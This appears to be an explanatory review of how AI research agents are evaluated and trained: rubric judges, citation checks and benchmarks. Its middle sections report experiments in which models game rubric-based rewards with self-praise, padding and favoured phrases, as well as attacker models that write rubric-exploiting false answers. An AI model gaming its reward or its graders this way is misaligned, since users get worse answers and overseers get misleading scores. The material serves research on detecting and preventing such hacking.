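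Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with researchers.

In comments on the forum LessWrong, readers questioned *TASTE*'s comparison of models with people. One pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgements but the models couldn't, and that human agreement beat chance only after discussion. A member of the team confirmed both points and granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which seems too short for a considered opinion.

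The 77% also applies only to the pairs that passed the filters. Without the filters, people would have shared almost no preference for a model to match. This supports the critics' doubts about preference as a standard, but human disagreement doesn't fully explain the models' poor results, since they also did poorly on the clearest cases.

Peer-review scores can also serve as the standard. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. It has twelve times as many items as *TASTE*, but its labels reflect disagreements among reviewers, who scored the finished papers rather than the proposals.

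*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures results instead of relying on human preferences. A model designs experiments on one of eight open-ended research problems, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. If the model reaches an expert's score with half the computing time, it counts as having twice the expert's taste in experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. So at least one model chooses experiments better than experts do when a score shows what worked. But a judge reading a proposal or a finished report doesn't get the feedback that comes from running experiments, so *TasteVal* can't show that such a model would judge either well.

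### What would settle the matter

One useful test would be to plant errors of different severity in sound reports. In the report on four-day week trials, a wrong founding date for one firm would be trivial, deleting the warning about volunteers would be serious, and presenting hourly output as weekly output would be fatal. A good judge should lower its score by very different amounts for these errors. The test would also need harmless rewordings, because without them a judge that marked down every edited report would appear to catch every error.

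For errors that agents make on their own, the test needs several experts per report. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), close to the 68.4% agreement among Du and colleagues' experts. A perfect judge would agree with any one expert on only 80% of pairs, and the expert's errors on the rest would look like the judge's. The majority of three experts would be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so about half as many errors would be wrongly attributed to the judge.

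Sometimes neither report is better, and the experts want different things. Adding experts won't remove that disagreement, but it will reveal it. A judge that contradicts a 5–0 vote is probably wrong, while one that contradicts a 3–2 vote may only match the minority view. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts needed about 90 minutes to rate and rank three reports on one question. At that pace, five experts would need a total of 750 hours to each cover 100 questions, roughly a quarter of the time it took to write the criteria for ResearchRubrics.

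## What happens when agents are trained on rubric scores?

A judge that makes occasional mistakes can still be useful for comparing finished reports, but its mistakes matter more in training. When developers reward an agent for its rubric score, training reinforces whatever raises the score, including habits that raise it only because the judge is wrong.

### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning assigns a numerical reward to each of a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Open-ended questions have no answer key to base the reward on, so developers use the weighted rubric score instead.

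All the training experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the judge gives every answer ten points too many, the extra points cancel out, but if it overrates a feature that only some answers have, the model learns to produce that feature more often.

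Tests of a judge's agreement with experts can easily miss a feature that the judge wrongly rewards. Suppose a judge always overrates reports that praise themselves, and 1% of ordinary reports do so. The judge could still grade 99% of ordinary reports correctly. If training raises the share of self-praising reports to 60%, the same judge will grade at most 40% correctly.

### Quality, bias and noise

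Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is credit for features that don't make the answer better. Noise is random error, which slows training but doesn't push it in a consistent direction. Reward hacking, or gaming the training reward, occurs when average bias rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls.

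Suppose an agent writes ten-paragraph reports on the four-day week. Each paragraph of evidence adds 6 points of true quality, and the judge gives it 6 points. A paragraph praising the report's own rigour adds no quality, but the judge gives it 9 points.

| Evidence paragraphs | Self-praise paragraphs | True quality | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 9 | 1 | 54 | 9 | 63 |
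| 8 | 2 | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| 6 | 4 | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Each swap raises the score by 3 points but lowers quality by 6. If no report contained self-praise before training, the judge would have ranked them all correctly, so testing it on those reports would have revealed no errors.

### Training with a planted bias

Real judges have several biases at once, and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore introduced one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model then added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a friendly closing, a fixed format or self-praise. They used the score without the bonus, or "clean" score, as a stand-in for true quality.

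In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the rewarded feature was rare for that kind of task, and the model never began to exploit it. In one medical run, the share of high-scoring answers with a favoured closing phrase rose from 20% to 60% in only 18 training steps.

Self-praise took longest to appear, at around step 460 on one task and 478 on the other, while friendly closings took off by step 68. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, so rewarding good answers initially held it back. A developer who checked only the first few hundred steps would have missed it. It also did the most damage on separate benchmarks:

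| Training reward | Instruction-following score | Medical score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for a friendly closing | no hacking | 43.2 |

Two of the hacked medical models still beat the original, so a developer who compared only the models before and after training would have seen an improvement. To see the loss, the developer would have to compare them with the model trained on the clean score.

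The bonus was large, at half the maximum rubric score, although a bonus of 0.3 produced the same habit later in the one medical run that used it. The same model produced both the clean score and the bonus, so the clean score includes that model's natural biases. Two of the paper's authors checked answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean scores by an average of 0.095. The experiment shows how a model exploits an existing bias, but it can't show how large the biases of ordinary judges are.

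### Training with a judge's own errors

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score its answers against rubrics. An independent panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

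Every 25 steps, the team counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met all three panel models rejected. The table also shows how much longer the answers became and how their overall quality changed when a model rated them on a seven-point scale without the rubric.

| Run | Judge's agreement with panel before training | New credit the panel rejected | Growth in length | Change in quality |
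|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Science, weak judge | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medical, strong judge | 92% | 15–21% throughout | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, strong judge | 92% | 19–28% throughout | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, yet the share of its new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. Random errors explain part of this rise, because even at a constant rate they make up more of the new credit once real improvement stops. But random errors alone wouldn't keep raising the total, and the weak judge's scores rose until the end of training or very close to it. On the medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

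Training with the weak judge also raised and then lowered scores on HealthBench, which the team did not use for training. The model improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7%. (The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its own scores give 19%.) The weak judge's own scores didn't indicate when to stop training. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share of rejected credit still rose by about 25 points.

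### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

The weak judge usually erred by accepting a criterion that the answer had met only partly, by implication, or on a related point. The strong judge made these errors about a seventh as often. But quality fell even with the strong judge, which suggests that the rubrics were also flawed.

To separate the two causes, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the original medical model and the one trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubric, it rated the trained model higher for completeness (by 1.07 points out of 7), but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91).

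The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of presentation, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria the model met rose from 26% to 60%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met slipped from 52% to 50%. Answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria also made more false claims, but only because they made more claims overall, and the proportion that were false was no higher.

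The four-day week rubric could fail in either way. The judge could wrongly credit the snippet report for a distinction between hourly and weekly output that isn't in the report, and a stronger judge would fix that. But if a sentence were added to the report just to meet that criterion, the judge would be right to give the credit. A stronger judge wouldn't help in that case, because the problem is that the rubric has no penalty for a false figure.

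However, even the "rubric-free" comparison gave the models some grading criteria. Its instructions listed five qualities to rate, including conciseness, and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The models were therefore applying a broader standard that disadvantaged long answers, though some users might prefer those answers because they are more complete. The lower ratings for factual correctness are harder to excuse, but they also came from models rather than doctors.

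### ImpossibleRubrics: attacking machine-written rubrics

Training needs thousands of rubrics, so developers usually have models write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such rubrics reward honest answers on 169 tasks where the evidence can't support the conclusion the user wants. Each task comes with a small set of documents and a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The rubric's writer doesn't see the certificate.

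One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and don't give this probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", confusing an absence of evidence with evidence of no effect. An answer that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100, while one that said the documents gave no probability scored 36.

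To find such failures, the team had Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and write the highest-scoring answer it could, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this attack and a prepared honest answer. Opus 5 then checked the attack against the certificate. A rubric failed if the attack violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest answer.

Across 150 tasks, the failure rates of rubrics from 11 models ranged from 8% (Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the difficult tasks, and rubrics from seven of the 11 models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can give an attacker a list of false claims to make. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their failure rates, but only to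 between 22% and 49%.

These rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. The team took 45 attacks on Opus 5's rubrics and changed only the model that compared the attacks with the certificates. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rubrics written directly from the certificates never failed, but that result is close to guaranteed because the checker used the same certificates. The benchmark is good evidence that machine-written rubrics can reward false claims, but it does not reliably show how often this happens.

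An instructed attacker is also a harsher test than ordinary sampling. On 18 of the difficult tasks, another model wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the team picked the one that scored highest on a rubric by Claude Opus. The chosen answer broke the certificate on 28% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. Whenever the chosen answer failed, none of the five was honest. Using the rubric to choose among a few ordinary answers made the result more honest, even on tasks where rubrics often fail under attack.

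### Stopping in time

The simplest defence is to stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need an outside panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely the same model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

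Wang, Hao and colleagues instead had an AI agent compare early and late answers in the training logs. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps across the six hacked runs, at about five cents per run. But the hacks were planted habits that left visible traces in the text, and a gradual loss of accuracy would be harder to spot.

Neither method fixes the reward. Stopping early also wouldn't have solved the rubric problem in the strong-judge runs, where the panel's rubric scores kept rising while its ratings without the rubric fell.

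### DR Tulu: changing the rubric during training

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains an open deep-research agent of the same name, with 8 billion parameters, and updates the rubric as the agent changes. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the agent's answers to a question, along with the pages the agent retrieved, and writes new criteria. Some reward useful findings that the existing rubric missed. Others penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which can raise the agent's citation score.

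To limit the cost, the system keeps the criteria that best separate the current answers and deletes any that give every answer the same score. The changing rubrics raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points compared with a fixed rubric based on an initial search. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean a higher benchmark score.

This defence can remove a particular weakness once the rubric-writing model has detected it, but the agent may then find another. The defence works worst on habits that every answer shares. If all the answers are padded, a criterion against padding gives them all the same score, so the system deletes it. The two-point gain doesn't show how much hacking the method prevents, because the benchmarks also use model judges and rubrics, and the paper didn't compare answers without them.

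### DeepRubric: evidence before questions

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by collecting evidence before writing the question and rubric. Its software splits a topic into narrower questions and finds documents that answer each one. A model then writes both the research question and its rubric from this tree of evidence, so the factual criteria are tied to particular documents. The rubric stays fixed during training.

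The team tested these rubrics by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The altered copy scored at least as high as the original in 46 cases (6%). With rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results, this happened in 99 cases (13%). After 75 training steps on the same questions, the average benchmark score was 67.1 with the evidence-based rubrics and 63.3 with the other rubrics.

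The full training run took 750 hours of GPU time and reached an average score of 68.3, about the same as DR Tulu's 68.2 after 9,700 hours on different hardware. Better rubrics seem to save a lot of computing time. Training for longer on the same 9,000 or so questions didn't help and sometimes lowered the scores, but doubling the number of questions allowed further gains. The agent may have been learning the peculiarities of its rubrics, although ordinary overfitting to the questions would produce the same results.

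DeepRubric makes it harder to get credit for a false fact that a criterion covers. But each question has only seven criteria on average, and none has a negative weight, so an agent that meets them all can add a page of false claims on other matters without lowering its rubric score. The test with planted errors used ordinary reports, and the team didn't repeat it on reports written to exploit the rubric.

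### RubricArmor: attacking the rubric first

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for exploits in a rubric before training begins. One AI agent writes a deliberately flawed answer that meets every criterion, and a separate quality judge confirms that the flaw is serious. Another agent then rewrites the rubric. A reviewer accepts the change only if the flawed answer no longer gets full marks and the new rubric keeps the valid criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times. For example, if the rubric for a geography question checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, the first agent can add that Paris is in Asia. The repaired rubric would also check the continent.

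The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics written in one go and 74% for the best rival method. Accuracy was 72% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing a flawed answer. Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on ordinary chat requests, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It led in all the comparisons that corrected for length or formatting, so longer answers alone don't explain its advantage.

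That is indirect evidence against hacking, since the team didn't track undeserved credit during training as Mahmoud and colleagues did. The method closes only the gaps that its attacker finds and its quality judge recognizes. The same model played all of these roles in the main experiment, so a false claim that it judges to be true could pass every stage. Part of the weakness therefore moves from the rubric to the quality judge, as the team acknowledges. A research report also has far more places to hide a flaw than a chat reply, and seven rounds may not be enough to find many of them.

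### Rewarding individual steps

A single reward for the whole report also reinforces every step that led to it, useful or not. If the snippet report scored well, training would make the agent more likely to cite pages it hadn't opened. Scoring each step separately and rewarding only the useful ones could prevent this.

DR Tulu and DeepRubric both include a simple reward for using the search tools. In DeepRubric, it makes up a tenth of the total reward, alongside rewards for the rubric score, citations and format. An agent could earn it by running searches and ignoring the results. A reward for opening each cited page would be harder to earn without doing any research, but the agent could still open the page and misreport its contents. To prevent that, the reward would have to depend on whether the page supports the claim, which would give the agent a reason to exploit errors in that check.

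### Benchmarks that nobody trains on

Testing an agent on a benchmark doesn't change the agent, so a single test can't cause the drift seen in training. But developers test many versions and release the one that scores highest. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and differences in style shift their benchmark scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer would be about 3.7 points above the average despite being no better than the others. This selection has a much weaker effect than thousands of training steps, but it is enough to change the ranking of systems that are a few points apart.

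Training on rubrics can also raise a model's score on a benchmark it wasn't trained for. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical model scored 30.8% on HealthBench, up from 21.2% for the original model. But when the panel rated the HealthBench answers without the rubrics, it rated the trained model's slightly lower than the original's, at 4.41 out of 7 compared with 4.64. The habits the model had learned from its training rubrics also earned credit on HealthBench's rubrics, which doctors had written. HealthBench puts more weight on avoiding faults than the training rubrics did, which may be why quality fell less here.

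This makes research agents' gains on rubric benchmarks since 2025 harder to interpret, because Meituan and others train on similar rubrics. The two main hacking experiments used small models, and neither trained a research agent, so the size of the effect on today's best systems is unknown. Developers could measure it by having experts compare old and new reports on the same questions without a rubric and count the false claims in each.

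## Can citation checks catch invented and misused sources?

A grader using a rubric can give full marks to a false claim, but a citation at least gives the grader a source to check. More thorough citation checks reveal more but can take much longer. A program can confirm in a second that a link opens, but finding out whether an agent ignored contrary evidence may require repeating part of its research.

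### Six things to check

The table lists six checks, roughly from least to most effort. Each row describes an invented version of the furniture-maker claim that passes every check above it but fails the check in that row.

| Check | A report that gets this far and fails |
|---|---|
| The source exists | It cites a follow-up study of the furniture maker that nobody carried out |
| The link opens | It cites the real study, but at an address that returns an error |
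| The source supports the claim | It is the snippet report: the link works, but the page gives 8% as the rise in output per hour, not per week |
| The agent read the source | It correctly puts the rise in hourly output at 8%, but the agent took this from a news article and never opened the study it cites |
| The source is reliable | The agent read the study and reports it accurately, but the furniture maker ran the study itself and never explained how it measured output |
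| The report includes contrary evidence | It relies on a careful independent study, but omits two larger ones that the agent also read, which found no rise in hourly output |

An agent can fail a check without having done anything wrong. A dead link may have worked when the agent used it, and some sites block automated visitors. A working link doesn't prove much either, because an agent can invent a study and link to the home page of a real university.

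Most automatic graders stop after checking whether the source supports the claim. Checking whether the agent opened a page requires its working record, and the last two checks require some knowledge of the field. *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), a survey, found no benchmark that audits the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. ReportBench, one of the more thorough benchmarks it describes, compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones against the web.

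Agents may often leave out contrary evidence. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep-research agents, found that the agents gave highly one-sided answers to questions on debated subjects. A citation check can't detect this fault, because every sentence in a one-sided answer can have a real and relevant source. It also can't detect that an agent neglected part of the question. Zhan and colleagues audit this and other planning errors, as well as errors in summarizing.

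### From a sentence to a verdict

An automatic checker extracts the claims from a report, pairs each with its citations, fetches the cited pages and asks a model whether those pages support the claim. A mistake at any step can change the result.

Extraction means turning prose into statements that make sense on their own. Han and colleagues had people do this by hand for two reports. The evaluators replaced pronouns with the things they referred to and split up sentences that made several claims. The team used the resulting 728 claims to measure how many claims its software missed and therefore left unchecked.

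Pairing claims with sources is hard because writers don't put a citation after every sentence. Han and colleagues distinguish claims with their own citation, claims that rely on a citation elsewhere in the section or in an earlier section, recaps, statements that need no citation, and claims with no identifiable source. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training frontier models, accounts for agents that tend to cite a claim only the first time it appears. If nothing in the same paragraph supports or contradicts a claim, the judge looks for an already verified claim that implies it. This avoids penalizing a report for an uncited summary when the body has citations, but a careless judge could miss that the summary dropped a qualifier such as "per hour".

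Qualifiers can also be lost when a model summarizes a fetched page before the judge sees it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how well agents revise their reports, uses a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to summarize each page this way to save money.

The instructions to the judge in *CompareDR* (2026) guard against several of these mistakes. The judge sees passages from the page itself, never search snippets, and must preserve dates, denominators and conditions. It records partial support when a source supports only one part of a claim. A page that fails to load counts as missing evidence, not as a contradiction. The judge also decides separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the evidence as a whole does, so a true claim with the wrong citation gets a different result from a false claim.

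Claims that require arithmetic or evidence from several places are harder to check. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, used GPT-4o-mini to lay out the reasoning behind 24,000 examples from nine datasets. Most examples required only finding a statement in a text, and very few required combining sentences or working with numbers. A high score on such datasets is therefore weak evidence that a checker could verify the 25% figure in the shift-work report, which may not appear in any source because the agent calculated it. Numbers from an agent's own experiments need a different check, against the result files.

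### Precision and recall

*Citation precision* and *citation recall*, two of the measures in ScholarQA-CS2, summarize the verdicts by citation and by claim. Take an invented passage with five claims and four sources, A to D:

| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it | Claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most office-based firms maintained weekly output | A, B | A, B | Yes |
| The firms volunteered for the trials | A | A | Yes |
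| Half of the firms measured output by revenue | B, D | B | Yes |
| A furniture maker's weekly output rose 8% | C | None | No |
| Staff turnover fell | None | None | No |

Four of the passage's six citations, counting repeats, support their claims, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Three of the five claims are fully supported, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* instead measures "groundedness", the share of all claims that are supported, which is also 60% here, and "faithfulness", the share of cited claims that are supported, which is 3/4, or 75%. The same verdicts can therefore produce a score of 60%, 67% or 75%, depending on the measure.

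An agent can raise precision or recall without doing better research. If it deleted every citation except the one about volunteers, precision would rise to 100% while recall fell to 20%. If it deleted the last two claims, recall would rise to 100%. That would improve the report if both claims were false, but make it worse if staff turnover did fall and the reader needed to know.

### FACT and the reward for padding

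*DeepResearch Bench*, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, scores citations with FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) and scores report quality separately. According to Mei and colleagues, FACT checks whether the cited sources support the claims and reports two measures. *Citation accuracy* is a form of precision. *Effective citations per task* is the average number of supported citations in a report. It compensates for a weakness of citation accuracy, since an agent could score 100% on accuracy by citing one safe source.

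An agent can raise its citation scores by padding its report. Suppose the trials report has 40 citations, of which 30 support their claims, so its accuracy is 75%. The agent then adds 20 sentences giving the founding years of 20 firms, each with a correct link to the firm's website. Accuracy rises to 50/60, or 83%, and the number of effective citations rises from 30 to 50. The ten bad citations remain, and the reader has 20 more sentences to read.

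Rubric scores may be harder to inflate in this way. *RubricAtlas* padded 30 reports with 40% irrelevant text or with duplicated paragraphs, and neither of its two judges gave them detectably higher scores. But the test could rule out only gains above about 3 points. Text from an unrelated field is also easier to recognize as padding than a detail such as a firm's founding year.

Rubrics are worse at catching false facts than at catching missing material. The test of planted errors by Zhu and colleagues probably understates this problem, because it counted any fall in score as a success. *RubricAtlas* found that scores respond much more strongly to missing material. When the team deleted every passage that answered one of the rubric's questions, the score for that question fell by a median of 71% with one judge and 83% with the other. A rubric score can therefore reveal that an analysis is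 missing, but a report with wrong facts can still score well.

Citation measures also have the weakness of counting every claim equally. If the snippet report cites thirty sources and only its 8% figure is wrong, its accuracy is 29/30, or 97%, even though the error invalidates its only conclusion. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li et al., 2026) calls the general problem the "Mirage of Synthesis", in which fluent prose and well-matched citations can hide factual errors and bad reasoning. Graders could reduce this problem by reporting accuracy separately for the claims on which the conclusion depends.

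### Can a cheap model do the checking?

Liu and colleagues argue that a judge needs to be at least as capable as the model that wrote the report. But checking one citation is a much smaller job than grading a report, and a cheap model may be good enough for it. Leung, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested this in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026). They built a report with 624 claim-citation pairs on 25 subjects, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60% of its claims.

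Eight models judged whether each source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. One altered claim, for example, describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum. The table shows each model's agreement with the correct labels, measured by kappa.

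| Judge | Cost (cheapest = 1) | Relevance | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Price does not predict accuracy well here. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance and cost about 1/23 as much as Claude Opus 4.6, and the differences on support are small enough to be due to chance.

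The paper's headline figure is GPT-5-mini's F1 score of 0.908 on relevance. This is only slightly above the 0.885 that a program would score by accepting every source, since 79% of the sources were relevant. That program would also beat six of the eight judges on F1, even though its kappa would be zero, meaning no agreement beyond chance.

Judges with similar scores can also make opposite mistakes. About 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims. The published error rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 21 of these and wrongly accepted about 71 of the other 509, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 54 and wrongly accepted about 12. Three of the eight judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, accepted more citations than were labeled as supporting their claims, so they must have wrongly accepted more than they wrongly rejected. Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem is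 judges rejecting good citations therefore can't be true of every judge.

Judges' errors can distort a published accuracy rate. Suppose 80 of a report's 100 citations support their claims, and the two judges make errors at the same rates as in this test. GPT-5.4-mini would put the report's accuracy at about 68%, and GPT-OSS-120B would put it at about 43%.

The labels came mostly from models. Six models judged every citation, and one person then reviewed all 1,248 verdicts and decided the 378 on which the models disagreed. On the disputed verdicts about support, no model matched the reviewer more than 67% of the time, so the reviewer was not just following one model. The labels are therefore reasonable evidence of how closely a cheap judge matches a reviewed consensus of more expensive ones. They are much weaker evidence about mistakes that all six models share, because a reviewer who sees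 a unanimous verdict has little reason to doubt it.

Two of the tested judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six that produced the labels, and they came first and second on relevance. Leung and colleagues don't think this overlap explains their results on cost. On the disputed verdicts alone, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Claude Opus 4.6 on support. The test also used only one report, so the ranking of judges could easily change with another.

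### How often citations fail

If Leung and colleagues altered 60% of the claims, then roughly 250 of the 624 citations belong to claims they left alone. Only about 115 citations are labeled as supported, so more than half of the citations for unaltered claims apparently failed through ordinary errors.

Audits of existing systems give very different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on FACT ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep-research agent to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* found accuracies of 40% to 80%. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a study by Yuan and colleagues that found "citation hallucination" rates of 11% to 57% across commercial models. These audits used different questions and judges, and the judge alone could account for a gap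 of 25 points, as in the example of the report with 80 good citations. The figures support the conclusion that bad citations were common in the systems tested, but they don't establish a precise rate for the agents people use now.

Few of these figures separate invented sources from misused ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* points out that existing benchmarks for deep research check whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the cited address ever existed. They can therefore put a dead link and a fabricated one in the same category, even though only the dead link could be an accident.

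Onweller and colleagues check separately whether links open, whether sources are relevant and whether they support the claims. They tested 14 models and found that support was the hardest of the three to get right. Leung and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, report that the accuracy of support fell by about 42% as tool calls rose from 2 to 150. An agent that has collected more pages has more chances to mix them up, so a long list of sources doesn't guarantee that the agent used them correctly.

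### KPMG's report on AI agents

Human review can miss bad citations too. In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how organisations use AI agents. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others denied what it said about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

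GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, examined the KPMG report's 45 citations. InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on the analysis, reports that five citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 named real organisations or articles but changed the titles and added invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also estimated that about half of the report's claims were invented or wrongly attributed. For example, KPMG wrote that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' bookings by itself. Sara is actually a mobile assistant from 2023 that has no access to bookings.

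GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, and it inferred the use of AI from the errors. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) more cautiously says that KPMG "apparently" used AI to source parts of the report. But companies described in the report also disputed its claims. UBS called the claims about its AI agents factually incorrect, and the Swiss railway SBB denied that its passengers plan journeys with an AI tool that optimizes their carbon footprint.

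The report stayed in circulation for about eight months despite whatever review KPMG carried out. Checking 45 citations at five minutes each would have taken less than four hours, and much of the work needed no expertise. The 28 altered citations could also get past some automatic checkers. A search for the exact title would find nothing, but one that accepts close matches might find the real article and confirm that the source exists. The support check would then have to catch the error.

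InternetUA adds that false claims from the report had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini. An agent that opened KPMG's report while it was online and quoted it accurately would have passed the first four checks in the ladder. Only a check of the source's reliability could have stopped the false claim about Emirates from spreading.

### What would settle whether support checks are enough

To measure how well a support checker handles the mistakes agents actually make, researchers need ordinary reports from current agents, with human labels for each claim. They also need archived copies of the cited pages as the agent saw them, because a page that changes after the run can make a correct citation look wrong or an incorrect one look right.

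A single expert's label isn't reliable enough. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave doctoral-level specialists claims whose correct labels the team already knew. Without help, the specialists labeled only 60.8% correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after rounds of auditing, which suggests that people are better at reviewing a disputed label and its evidence than at labeling a claim from scratch.

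The sample must also be large, because most citations in a decent report are good. If 10% are bad, researchers would need to label 2,000 citations to find about 200 bad ones. That is enough to estimate the share of bad citations that a checker wrongly accepts to within about four percentage points. At five minutes per citation, three labellers who each checked all 2,000 would need 500 hours in total.

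Even a perfect support checker might not be enough, so the study should also include 100 reports in which every claim has support. Experts could research each question independently, and researchers could count how many of the reports' conclusions the experts reject. If they rejected two, graders could safely stop at checking support, but if they rejected twenty, graders would also have to check the reliability of the sources and look for missing evidence. *DeepTRACE* found one-sided answers, which suggests that experts would reject more than a few conclusions, at least on debated questions.

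## Does reading the working record expose shortcuts?

A citation check can compare the snippet report's 8% with the furniture study, but no outside source reports the result of an agent's own experiment. To check that result, a grader has to read the code, logs and result files. Supporters of process checks want every agent-written paper to come with this record. Sceptics point out that records are long and often incomplete, and that the agent writes part of them itself.

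### Five shortcuts that a paper can hide

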